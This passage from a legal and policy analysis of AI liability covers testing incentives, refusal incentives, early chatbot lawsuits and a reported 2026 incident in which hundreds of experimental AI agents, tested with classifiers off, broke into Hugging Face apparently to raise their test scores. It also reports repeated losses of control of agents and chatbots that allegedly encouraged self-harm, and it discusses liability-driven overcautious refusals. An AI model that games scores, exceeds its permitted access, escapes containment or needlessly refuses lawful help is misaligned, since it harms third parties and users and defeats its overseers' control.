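Car recalls provide more direct evidence that lawsuits can remove dangerous products from use. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined American recalls that followed lawsuits, including those over General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. These recalls were on average four times larger than others, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice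 & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue.

The comparison doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the recalls, because a defect that hurts many people is more likely to lead to both lawsuits and a large recall. The General Motors case is more persuasive. Jacob and Shapira write that the ignition problem had been known for years in a heavily regulated industry, but regulators acted only after several victims' families had sued. Steinzor (2015) reports in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* that the administrator of the company's compensation fund had acknowledged 104 deaths by mid-2015.

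### Why testing can be a legal risk

Claimants can use the documents that make a recall possible against the carmaker. Their lawyers increasingly base class actions on carmakers' recall materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025), a law firm's advice to the industry. Even a voluntary recall can lead to a lawsuit. The firm recommends that legal, compliance and technical staff coordinate what they write about recalls. A carmaker that follows this advice may still recall the cars, but its engineers may write less candidly about what went wrong.

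In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argues that liability can discourage a company from investigating whether its products cause harm. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific research linking the two. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but the results could help claimants win. If it does none, claimants will usually fail, because neither they nor the government are likely to do it. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on sale, though weak regulation and a lack of market pressure also contributed.

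In the five-source example, a failure costs $100m and the total risk is 5%. Suppose victims can prove their case 20% of the time if the developer has done no testing, but 80% of the time if they can use its test results. Testing would reveal the fine-tuning problem, and a $1m precaution would reduce it.

| Developer's choice | Precaution | Risk of failure | Chance victims prove their case | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
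|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $0 | 5% | 20% | $1m | $5m |
| Tests and fixes fine-tuning | $1m | 3% | 80% | $3.4m | $4m |

Even if the test is free to run, it leaves the developer $2.4m worse off and saves society $1m. This happens under strict liability too, because victims must still prove that the model caused their harm. Strict liability therefore doesn't fully solve Rane's paradox, in which the law rewards developers for not knowing about risks. Ramakrishnan adds that evidence of a known danger can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering, whichever liability rule applies.

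Wagner limits the argument to harms that are slow to appear and have several possible causes. It applies less to the bromide poisoning, where the conversation and a blood test could provide much of the evidence. It would apply more to a chatbot that gradually made some users dependent or delusional, since other things in their lives could have had the same effect, and perhaps only the developer would have enough data to tell whether the chatbot was the cause.

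Wagner also distinguishes questions that science can't answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with another three million. Giving a language model three million prompts is much cheaper and faster. Developers therefore have less excuse for not knowing how often a model fails, although they still have to think of the right prompts.

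One remedy is to make companies pay more if they don't investigate their products' risks. Wagner wants the law to make manufacturers responsible for basic safety testing. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) goes further and proposes liability rules that would require companies to investigate widespread harms they have chosen not to learn about. In the example above, if courts presumed that an untested model had caused the harm, the developer would expect to pay $5m without testing and $3.4m with it, so it would test.

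Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for harmful incidents, fail to disclose them or don't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company hadn't hired such investigators. In the example, damages for an untested model would have to exceed 3.4 times the victim's loss to make testing worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully correct developers' incentives.

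### Releasing a model that leaves no logs

A developer's choice of how to release its model also affects what evidence exists. A developer that publishes the weights has no logs of what users do, so Ramakrishnan warns that the causation requirement may reward this riskier kind of release.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that causes $100m of harm if the developer keeps it on its servers, and a 2% chance if it publishes the weights. Victims can prove the model was used 90% of the time with the developer's server logs, but only 10% of the time if the weights are published and there are no such logs. Under strict liability, publishing the weights doubles the expected harm from $1m to $2m but cuts the developer's expected liability from $900,000 to $200,000.

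Negligence can reverse this incentive. A developer that kept the model on its servers and took reasonable care would owe nothing. If a court would consider publishing the model careless, the developer would still face $200,000 in expected damages for doing so, making the safer release cheaper. This is a substantial advantage of negligence, but it depends on courts being willing to question a decision to publish.

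Legal risk is unlikely to be the main influence on whether a developer publishes its model's weights. A developer that sells access to its model would lose much of that income by publishing them. If it were worried about lawsuits, it could more easily keep selling access and delete its logs sooner. Users' privacy is a good reason to delete logs, but protecting it can make faults harder to find, as Anthropic's engineers learned in August 2025.

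### Information that lawsuits force out

Lawsuits can also reveal information a company has withheld. In one of Jacob and Shapira's examples, the chemical company DuPont released the toxic substance C8 for decades without telling the public or regulators. A farmer who lived next to its West Virginia plant sued, and the case brought out internal documents about the danger. These documents, and the press coverage that followed, eventually led the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate C8.

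Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, likewise argues that lawsuits produce valuable information about the costs and benefits of precautions. Some government agencies produce such information too, but Hemel thinks courts have advantages, including that they are further removed from interest groups and that the opposing parties have similar amounts at stake. The information could help a regulator that doesn't know where foundation models fail, because one victim's lawsuit might identify a fault that other developers should look for.

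Jacob and Shapira expect negligence cases to reveal more than strict liability cases, because the court must ask whether the defendant could reasonably have avoided the harm. Customers can use that information to decide whether to switch to a competitor. Strict liability spares the court from having to find the source of a failure, but as a result the lawsuit may not help anyone prevent the next one.

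Doctors' preferences offer some support for this theory. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, even though strict liability would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira attribute the lobbying to fear that a finding of negligence would damage doctors' reputations. They describe the overall evidence for the reputational benefits of lawsuits as only suggestive.

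Settlements greatly reduce how much the public learns. Most cases settle, and the settlements are usually confidential because a company will pay more for silence and the victim may have little reason to refuse. General Motors settled one family's ignition-switch case confidentially in September 2013, five months before it began recalling the cars. Jacob and Shapira would have judges consider the public's interest before approving secrecy, and would create a way to unseal documents under certain conditions. They don't want to ban secret settlements, since a ban might push companies to settle before anyone has produced documents.

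The evidence from AI developers is limited, but it suggests that testing can help a developer in court. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by saying that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on mental health, and by pointing to its published safety scorecard. Several other claimants allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Both arguments give developers a reason to test. The chemical companies Wagner describes had less reason, because their victims could rarely prove causation without the companies' own research.

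It is less clear whether developers will publish damaging results. OpenAI admitted that it overruled its expert testers in April 2025, which a claimant could cite as evidence of carelessness. It gave a more detailed account of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but that habit hadn't hurt anyone. A similarly detailed account of a failure that had seriously injured someone would be much stronger evidence of openness.

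### Useful answers that a developer might withhold

Users may sue over a harmful answer but almost never over a needless refusal. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make this imbalance worse. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most want to avoid an accident, but a few want to harm themselves. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for every resulting injury, so it has reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the information was unreasonable.

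As with the decision to release a model, the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose that answering a million such questions is worth $500,000 to users beyond what they pay, earns the developer $50,000, and causes $200,000 of expected harm. Society gains $350,000 if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $150,000, so it makes the model refuse.

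The subsidy that Shavell and Weil favour would change this decision only if it depended on the model answering. A $10m research grant would have no effect, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. A payment of 50 cents per answer would match the benefit to users and make answering worthwhile.

But the same payment would subsidize answers that tell a suicidal user how much medicine is fatal. To avoid this, officials would have to estimate the value of different answers to different users, and revise the payments as the model changed. Ramakrishnan's objection that officials can't target subsidies this precisely is therefore persuasive for individual answers, but a simpler subsidy could work for a separate product with a clear public benefit, such as a tool for diagnosing rare diseases.

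A negligence standard reduces excessive caution but doesn't remove it. Trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so a careful developer may still prefer to refuse requests. Ramakrishnan notes that judges can limit this by dismissing some claims before they reach a jury. Liability may also lead developers to sell to businesses rather than consumers when both are equally profitable, because some consumers have mental health problems that make a chatbot riskier for them.

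Developers are aware of the danger of excessive caution. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic contrasts useful, frank information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which helps consumers with questions about their health, after several families had sued the company. The current threat of lawsuits hasn't stopped developers from offering medical advice, but courts don't yet apply strict liability to chatbots.

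A developer can also limit a risky function without removing it, which gives it more options than a company that must either sell a product or withdraw it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity. Anthropic said it did this because of the risk of serious misuse, so this isn't evidence that it was responding to liability.

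### Vaccine makers before and after 1986

Parents in the United States sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, because they believed it had caused brain damage in their children. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the makers faced nine such lawsuits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

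Congress created a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986, funded by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the scheme before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If a child has an injury on an official list that appeared within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that families who reject the scheme's decision can't sue on the ground that the vaccine should have had a safer design.

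The vaccine market recovered after Congress limited manufacturers' liability. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits the change with reviving vaccine research, bringing several new vaccines to market and partly stabilising prices. Scientific advances and government purchases also helped, so simply comparing the years before and after 1986 can't isolate the effect of limiting liability. Even so, two manufacturers left during the wave of lawsuits, which is strong evidence that liability can drive out a useful product.

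It is less clear whether the lawsuits made vaccines safer. Geistfeld cites a study by Richard Manning that found liability had reduced demand for childhood vaccines, but replies that this doesn't settle whether liability was worthwhile, because the higher costs might have paid for lower risk. The case for liability is weak for the DTP vaccine, since later research mostly failed to confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. Manufacturers were therefore paying to defend themselves against claims of harm that their product probably hadn't caused.

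Vaccines and foundation models both benefit people who don't pay for them. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect others, and a model may help a researcher whose work benefits many people. But a DTP vaccine manufacturer couldn't make each dose safer for a particular child the way a developer can adjust a model's answers. Excessive liability is therefore more likely to make a chatbot refuse requests unnecessarily than to remove it from the market.

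The vaccine scheme would also be hard to copy for general-purpose AI. Its list of injuries depends on knowing what a vaccine might do, whereas a general chatbot could contribute to anything from poisoning to a bad investment. American regulators also assess vaccines before companies can sell them, so limiting liability leaves an important safeguard in place. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue for replacing some liability with safety standards when society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. For foundation models, those standards would first have to be reliable.

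### Liability and new inventions

Liability can encourage invention as well as discourage it. A company that pays for injuries can save money by inventing a safer product, and more than half of the companies in the 1987 survey had increased their research spending because of liability. Geistfeld also cites Viscusi and Moore, who found that liability increased firms' incentives to make products safer up to a point, beyond which it made new products unprofitable. Ten groups of industries were at or near that point in the mid-1980s.

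Studies of medical devices have found both effects. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) examined state laws that limited doctors' and hospitals' liability. Inventors in those states then patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where malpractice claims were common. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had created demand for devices that made treatment safer. The laws didn't seem to affect the most valuable inventions.

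Galasso and Luo (2022) found the opposite effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, a study of suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants. Vitek had made jaw implants with DuPont's Teflon. After the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted implant makers' access to these essential materials. Patenting of new implants fell sharply, but patenting of the plastics didn't change significantly.

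Suppliers of plastics for medical implants are probably the closest comparison for a developer whose model other companies build into their products. The developer may also earn little from a particular medical use and face large claims if it goes wrong. It could respond by banning medical uses, which would leave its own research unaffected but stop other companies from building useful tools. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such claims, provided that the materials met the agreed specifications. A similar rule for AI would need a specification precise enough to cover errors such as misplaced decimal points, or it would protect developers from claims over their own mistakes.

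## What do the first lawsuits over general-purpose models show?

Courts have begun to hear claims over chatbots and AI agents, so the evidence no longer comes only from vaccines, cars and implants. Most of the new evidence is still allegation. A complaint gives the claimant's version of events, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it decides only that the claimant could win if that version proved true.

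### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, failure to warn and defective design. She blamed training data that contained toxic and sexual material, as well as flaws in the app that have little to do with how the model works, such as the lack of a proper age check.

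Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions" within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech.

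Garcia could therefore continue without proof of why the model produced any particular sentence. A jury can decide whether a chatbot popular with teenagers needs an age check without hearing evidence about training data. The distinction would help the bromide patient less, because his complaint is about a single answer. OpenAI could call that answer an idea within the app, so he would do better to argue that ChatGPT lacked a safeguard for questions about eating chemicals.

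Google stayed in the case as the alleged maker of a component because the judge found that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A supplier that takes a substantial part in integrating its component can be liable even if the component itself is sound.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The ruling that the app was a product is still only one trial judge's view, based on a complaint, and other courts are free to reject it. Because the companies did not publish the terms, other developers can't tell what omitting an age check might cost them. They also can't see how the two companies divided the payment, which would have been early evidence of how a model supplier and a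 chatbot company value their shares of the blame.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that GPT-4o had told him how to kill himself. The Raines blame the company's decisions more than any part of the model. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before Google, and later relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations.

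Florida makes a similar claim in its suit against OpenAI. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff to release GPT-4o before Google's product. This second allegation adds little evidence, since lawyers in both cases could have relied on the same press reports.

OpenAI responds to the claim that it rushed testing by saying that GPT-4o passed its tests. On causation, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

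A good test result is a weaker defence if the test didn't resemble the conversations that went wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. If its tests used mostly short exchanges, GPT-4o could have passed them and still been dangerous to someone who talked to it for months. The Raines could make this argument without explaining why the safeguards weaken. The 100 referrals help OpenAI's case, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a danger and continued the conversation.

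The causation defence is harder to answer because it concerns Adam's life, so even a complete explanation of GPT-4o's behaviour wouldn't settle it.

### The other ChatGPT cases

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they rely on ordinary product liability theories (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Five of the eight cases in the claimants' motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy,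 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

Coordinating lawsuits may help claimants who can't identify the source of the failure. A developer can dismiss one family's conversations as a freak event, but a dozen families who share access to the developer's internal documents can look for a pattern and for evidence of how often its monitoring detected similar conversations.

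In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that, in his view, a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and the risk of users harming themselves may differ from the risk of their harming others. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. But it suggests that OpenAI's knowledge of one danger won't automatically count as knowledge of the other, even if both come from the chatbot's tendency to agree with users.

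OpenAI relies on a similar point in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company wants the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Because this argument is about the unpredictability of the user rather than the model, California's ban on blaming the AI wouldn't prevent it even if the ban applied in Florida.

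Developers have had less success with Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. VandeHei and Allen (2026) explain in *Behind the Curtain* that the defence fails because the law doesn't cover what a platform itself creates.

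### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents took part, apparently to get data that would improve their test scores, according to a legal complaint that draws on OpenAI's own account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

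OpenAI accepts that its agents did this, but it and its critics disagree about the source of the failure. Its spokesperson described "misaligned model activity", which suggests a problem with training, since the models pursued a good score in a way that OpenAI had not intended. Its critics point to the conditions of the test. OpenAI had turned off its classifiers, the programs it normally uses to detect and block requests for high-risk hacking. The Iowa Attorney General, part of a coalition of states, blames a badly managed security test.

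Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) develop this criticism most fully in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They used OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the weeks before the break-in. Staff saw warning signs in late May. After a more serious alert in early July, they made partial fixes, then resumed the tests three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The researchers call this an ordinary failure of safeguards. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the models misbehaved may end up making the company's defence for it.

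Both explanations could be true, since training may explain why the agents attacked another company, while weak containment explains why they were able to. A court hearing a negligence claim could focus on containment without settling the question about training. It would ask what OpenAI knew in early July and whether a reasonable developer would have resumed the tests.

METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wrote an independent report on the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues point out that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how good the company's own investigation was. A court would need evidence on at least the first two.

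Isolating a test, monitoring it and deciding whether to continue it are precautions that work whichever of the five sources of failure is at fault. This makes the incident easier for a court to judge, but it also weakens the argument that a regulator can't write a useful rule in advance. A regulator could require developers to stop a hacking test when agents reach systems outside it, without knowing why agents might do so.

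### Who suffered a loss that a court can compensate?

Hugging Face has the most obvious loss, because it had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems. A negligence claim could still be difficult. American courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, without injury to a person or damage to property, and they disagree about when interference with data counts as property damage. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which would clearly include breaking into a company's servers.

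California's computer crime law offers Hugging Face a better route. It lets the owner of a computer system sue for losses from unauthorised access, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. The owner doesn't have to show which part of the model failed, but must show that the defendant acted "knowingly".

Proving knowledge may be the main obstacle for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that the agents knew they lacked permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A court may doubt that software can know anything in the legal sense. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but that doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.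 The evidence of warnings in the weeks before the attack therefore matters more than any explanation of the agents' behaviour.

LASST doesn't seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to its suit. The group is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. That is a plausible basis for suing, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending staff time responding to an unfair practice. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

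Some victims will lose too little to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Hardly anyone would sue over a lost place in a fitness class, so even strict liability would give the developer little reason to prevent such incidents.

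The same is true of near misses. Because Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, its damages would be much smaller than the harm the agents might have caused elsewhere. Weil would add punitive damages for this kind of smaller accident, but Hugging Face, or another victim with a claim for damages, would have to sue first.

### Why product liability may not reach a model that was never sold

Strict product liability would be difficult to apply because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing internally and had not put on the market. The California Supreme Court established this liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), applying it to a manufacturer that places an article "on the market". Courts later allowed bystanders to recover as well as buyers, so Hugging Face's lack of a contract with OpenAI wouldn't matter.

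The limit has a historical explanation. Lawfare traces strict product liability to the spread of mass-produced goods, when the public could no longer inspect or understand how products were made. That reason applies at least as strongly to a model inside a laboratory, since outsiders know even less about it. Another reason for the doctrine is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries across its customers through prices. That reason applies less well to an experimental model, which has no customers yet, though its developer could still recover the cost from the products it sells.

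Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't require a sale. Tech Policy Press argues for applying it to the testing of advanced models, so that judges and juries would not have to decide from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires. Internal testing avoids one objection to using this rule for AI, which is that courts have refused to apply it to firms that merely sell something dangerous. Here OpenAI was carrying out the dangerous activity itself. The activity is also not in common use, since few companies run hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards off.

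Two obstacles to strict liability remain. The American Law Institute's summary of the rule requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and the harm to Hugging Face was digital and financial. The activity must also remain dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, so California's argument that better isolation would have prevented the break-in supports a negligence claim but weakens the case for strict liability.

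A claimant can still sue for negligence even if the company has sold nothing, but must show that the company was careless. That is easier here than in most cases because OpenAI has published so much about the incident. A developer that kept such an incident secret would be much harder to sue, especially if the victim never learned whose agents had broken in. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

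### California's suit of 16 November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right that the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

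California doesn't try to explain what in the models' training produced the behaviour, and it may not need to if it proves the 80 incidents. That many escapes would be strong evidence of poor containment whatever caused each one, whereas a single escape could be bad luck.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Evidence that competitors took the same risks would help OpenAI show that it behaved reasonably, but wouldn't be conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't supply radios. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes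 rogue* expects other companies to argue that they took reasonable measures, or that nobody could have foreseen what an agent did.

States have sometimes won public nuisance cases without tracing harm to its exact source. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up lead paint in older homes, although the state had not shown whose paint was in which home. California would still have to persuade a court that risky software testing interferes with a public right, which would considerably extend a doctrine that courts have mostly applied to physical hazards.

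California wants civil penalties, the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and an order to change those practices, whereas a victim's claim would make OpenAI pay for the harm it caused, as in Shavell's model. The penalties are at most $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 700 agents were one violation, the maximum would be $1.75m, too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. If each customer whom OpenAI misled about safety were one, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Counting agents or customers doesn't measure the harm from the attack, and profits are hard to calculate for models that OpenAI was only testing.

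A court can hold OpenAI responsible without knowing why its model failed, but it has to form a view of the cause to order the company to change its practices. California's complaint suggests better isolation and oversight, which would be useful whatever the cause. A more detailed order about how OpenAI trains its models would require the court to settle the technical dispute it could otherwise avoid.

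LASST's proposed order avoids this by prohibiting a result. It would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing its agents to do so, and would let the company decide how to comply. That preserves much of liability's advantage, though the order largely prohibits what is already illegal.

### The suit to stop development

Four days before California sued, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to prevent a larger disaster by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from continuing to develop the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but much of it concerns catastrophes that the companies' leaders have warned about.

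The claimants argue that the developers don't understand their systems well enough to protect the public from them, and treat uncertainty about the source of failure as a reason to stop everything. Liability is attractive when the source is unknown because a court acting after an accident can examine the failure and internal documents and measure the loss. The claimants give up that advantage by asking a court to act beforehand, when it must rely on forecasts to decide how much danger is acceptable, much as a regulator would but without a regulator's staff.

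A halt can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, it would give up a release worth $7m to avoid $5m of expected harm.

The claimants also face legal difficulties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits would succeed. Lotz reports that Florida made a similar request within its existing case in September, asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

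The companies' warnings are central to the claimants' evidence. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour, because every warning is evidence that the company foresaw the danger. If that happens, suits like this one could leave courts and regulators with less information, even if the claimants lose.

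Their best argument for acting early is that damages may be worthless after a catastrophe. They cite a securities filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A judge persuaded by this would still have to decide which research to stop and what evidence would allow it to resume.

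## Should liability replace advance regulation or work beside it?

Public Citizen and its allies are asking a judge to decide before an accident how much danger to allow, a decision legislatures usually make. A legislature could make that decision itself and leave the courts to deal with the harm that still happens. People who agree that developers should pay for harm disagree about how much the law should also require of them in advance.

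### The case for relying mainly on liability

Kretschmer and colleagues note that since the 1990s, lawmakers have mostly let companies build digital services first and held them liable only after they broke the law. Under EU rules from 2000, for example, a company that hosts users' material isn't liable for illegal content that it removes promptly after learning of it. Kretschmer and colleagues would take a similar approach to AI. Developers and deployers of continuously updated systems would share a duty to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and this duty would replace the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Governments could still ban systems they considered unacceptable.

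A company can sometimes correct a failure before it understands the cause. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, when it had only an early idea of what had gone wrong. But correction does little for irreversible harm. Fixing ChatGPT's answer about bromide would have protected the next user but wouldn't have helped the man already in hospital. A company that only had to correct its mistakes would also have little financial reason to prevent the first one, so the proposal depends on the damages that would accompany the duty to correct.

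Weil, who wants tort law to be the centrepiece of AI governance, argues that officials don't know enough to write detailed safety rules, and that strict liability doesn't require them to measure the danger first. Weil would still require developers to carry insurance, which is a form of advance regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has asked for both liability and advance regulation. Its open letter of March 2023, best known for proposing a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also called for new regulators, audits, certification and liability for harm caused by AI. Later that year, the institute asked the EU to make developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, partly because fault is hard to prove when a system is opaque.

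The White House favours lawsuits over new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt American law covers AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. If they are right, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely mainly on liability, because a government that wants fewer safety rules may first have to pass new liability rules.

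### Ramakrishnan's case for advance oversight

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Detailed rules seemed premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought AI safety was still poorly understood but highly dangerous capabilities were emerging. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the best basis for liability, but now calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

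Liability is inadequate because a developer can't pay for the largest disasters, and perverse because it can discourage a developer from looking for danger. Any company that might have to pay damages has this incentive not to look, but Ramakrishnan considers it especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise and information is inside the companies. Everyone else relies on them to find out, for instance, how a model might evade human control. Better information about such risks may be what AI governance needs most.

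Ramakrishnan would therefore require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and give independent firms or officials the power to check that they do it competently. The overseer would only have to recognise a poor investigation, which is easier than knowing where a model will fail, but still difficult when the best experts work for the company under review.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that the law could impose extra damages and make directors personally liable when a developer causes a catastrophe that it could plausibly have prevented with a precaution a comparable developer already used. This rule would draw on competitors' knowledge, so no regulator would need to choose the precaution, but it would do nothing about dangers that every developer had overlooked.

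### How a minimum standard and liability work together

Shavell's 1984 model of liability and regulation also covers a firm that must both meet a safety standard and pay for any harm it causes. The firm takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that its expected damages justify, whichever is greater.

Suppose two developers can each choose no safety testing, basic testing for $1m or thorough testing for $3m. The risk of a failure is 5% with no testing, 3% with basic testing and 2% with thorough testing. A failure at the small developer would cause $100m of harm, but the developer has only $40m to pay for it. A failure at the large developer, which has more users, would cause $400m of harm, and that developer can pay in full. The regulator must set the same standard for both.

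| Legal rule | Small developer | Large developer | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | No testing | Thorough testing | $16m |
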